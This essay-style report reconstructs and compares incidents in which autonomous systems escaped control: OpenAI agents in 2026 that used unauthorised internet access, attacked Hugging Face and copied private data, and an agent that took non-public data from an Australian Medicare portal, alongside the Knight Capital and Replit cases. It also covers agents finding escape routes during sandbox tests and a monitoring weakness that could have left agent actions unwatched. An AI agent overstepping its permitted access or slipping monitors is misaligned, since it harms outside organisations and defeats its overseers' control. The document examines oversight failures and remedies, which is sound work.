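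Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The entry for 27 June is an allegation in a lawsuit by the State of California, as described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents using internet access they should not have had |
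| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff took the activity for part of a test |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed testing within days |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |
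| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to work out that its own agents were responsible. By then, Hugging Face's disclosure had been public for four days. OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, according to a company presentation cited in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

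Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there had been earlier chances to act. If California's account is correct, the monitoring tool correctly raised an alert on 27 June, but staff misread it. The mistake is understandable, since an agent in a cybersecurity test is supposed to look for weaknesses, and it shows that alerts are of limited use when permitted activity closely resembles forbidden activity.

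OpenAI also says the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May. The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands what a system can do and will take responsibility for it. At OpenAI, the people who had seen the behaviour appear not to have been the ones who decided whether to continue testing.

Once OpenAI understood the problem, it began stopping test runs on the day of the alert and later isolated the model mainly responsible. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but could not switch off OpenAI's agents. Its security team spent two weeks repairing the damage, according to the lawsuit. Some of the harm may be permanent, because the agents obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some of it to a public page, where others could have downloaded it.

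### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent obtained non-public data from an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything.

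Emails and texts released by the Australian government show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence, here in Australian time:

- **19 June:** The agent gets into the portal between about four and five in the morning, when it is still 18 June in the United States.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing old test and training runs.
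- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it by email. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

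Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to learn more before contacting anyone, and that it has learned to give notice even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email.

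A stop button would have been little help in this case. Services Australia controlled the portal but did not know that anything had happened, and the agent had presumably finished its work weeks before OpenAI found out. OpenAI discovered the incident through its logs. Information Age reports that the company was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records.

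### Disclosures and lawsuits since September

OpenAI revealed on 25 September that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). By the next day it had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

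On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that his office counts at least 80 cyber incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, and accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. Infobae reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of the 80 public.

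OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, published a detailed report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Australian government has set up a task force and is considering further regulation. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

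OpenAI has apologised in one country and is defending itself in court in another, but nobody has yet settled what it owes to the organisations its agents entered. That question was simpler in Knight's case, because the firm bore most of the loss itself and a rule already required it to have the controls it lacked.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has also shown that it can halt its own work. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety.

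OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access during training on the 20th. It announced the pause on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October. California's complaint says the suspension lasted only five days, while OpenAI gives 11 in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The two figures are compatible if the complaint counts from the announcement and OpenAI counts from the incident.

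If OpenAI did stop training on 20 September, it responded much faster than it had in July. The improvement is encouraging, but most of the public information about it comes from OpenAI.

The pauses are good evidence that people at OpenAI can still halt systems on the company's own computers and will sometimes accept a delay to do so, but much weaker evidence that the company will know when to halt them.

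During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found routes to the internet, which the company says it closed before training resumed. It also says it found no easy way for them to hide from its monitors. But in an earlier pilot review, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that could have left hundreds of agents' actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the groups it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the repairs.

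### Time to notice and time to stop

Knight's staff noticed unusual positions almost immediately but took about 45 minutes to stop the program. Eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI received the alert that led to its investigation, and it began stopping test runs that same day. In the Medicare portal incident, discovery and reporting took up nearly all the time.

These failures need different remedies. Knight needed an automatic limit, or at least a standing instruction to disconnect first and investigate later. Assuming losses built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have reduced them from $460 million to about $50 million. OpenAI needed people who could recognise a warning in May or June and had the authority to act on it. A better off switch would have made little difference, because OpenAI could already halt its tests.

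The bot's owner was also not always the first to notice a problem. Lemkin, a customer, discovered the deleted database. Hugging Face made the intrusion public before OpenAI knew of its own role. Services Australia didn't notice at all. Companies would be unwise to rely on outsiders to detect what their agents are doing. An organisation also has to be ready for warnings, because checking an inbox only once a day delays the response.

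Knight's script did far more financial damage in 45 minutes than Replit's agent did, because it could trade without a working limit. Lemkin got his data back because Replit kept earlier versions. These differences came from access, speed and backups. Four cases from such different organisations are not enough to show that scripts are more dangerous than agents.

### What case reports can establish

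A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. Such cases show that a broker can fail to notice a runaway program in time, and that an agent can disobey an instruction even when its user wrote it in capital letters. Detailed cases also show where the delay arose, which can't be learned from a survey of executives about whether they could stop an agent.

Case reports cannot establish how common such failures are without a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of test and training runs. If the 80 incidents came from two billion runs, the rate would be one in 25 million. But most of those runs may have given the agent no opportunity to reach anything outside. If only 10,000 runs gave it that opportunity, the rate among them would be one in 125. Neither rate would apply to agents in ordinary use, which usually have more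 safeguards.

The known incidents are only the ones somebody noticed, as with the errors that executives report in surveys. OpenAI found the Medicare incident because it started a large review after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI notified about a hundred organisations, but there may have been fewer incidents than that, since one incident may have affected several organisations.

Incident reports can be incomplete or wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry labelled "AI generated" in a public database of AI incidents, attributes "permanent data loss" to Replit's agent, although Lemkin recovered his data.

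METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had commissioned it and asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the days OpenAI took to realise what had happened. The public has to rely on OpenAI and a state that is suing it for information about those events.

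Even an accurate report can make a failure look easier to prevent than it was. Readers now know that the 97 emails at Knight mattered, but staff received them among many messages they were used to ignoring. To judge whether people should have caught the warning, an investigator would need to know how many similar messages had turned out not to matter.

### The four incidents compared

| Question | Knight Capital, 2012 | Replit, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 | Medicare portal, 2026 |
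|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the bot permitted to do? | Split customers' orders and send them to exchanges | Build an app, with access to its live database | Attempt cybersecurity tasks in isolation | Research medical spending |
| Who noticed? | Knight's senior staff | The user | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI, in a review of old runs |
| How long did that take? | Minutes from the market's opening, after 97 emails that nobody acted on | Exact time unclear; the user reported the loss and recovery on 18 July | Eight days to OpenAI's alert, nine to its discovery of its own role | Up to 54 days, then at least 29 more to notify Australia |
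| Who could stop it? | Knight, which took about 45 minutes | The user could leave, but could not enforce a freeze | OpenAI, which began on the day of its alert | OpenAI, but it found out weeks too late |
| What could people undo? | Knight could get out of the positions, but at a loss of over $460 million | The user restored the database | OpenAI could isolate the model, but not recall every copy of the data | The agency could repair the portal, but not undo the access |
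| Who answered for it? | Knight paid a $12 million settlement | Replit's chief executive promised a refund and changes | OpenAI disclosed its role and faces a lawsuit from California | OpenAI apologised, and Australia is still investigating |
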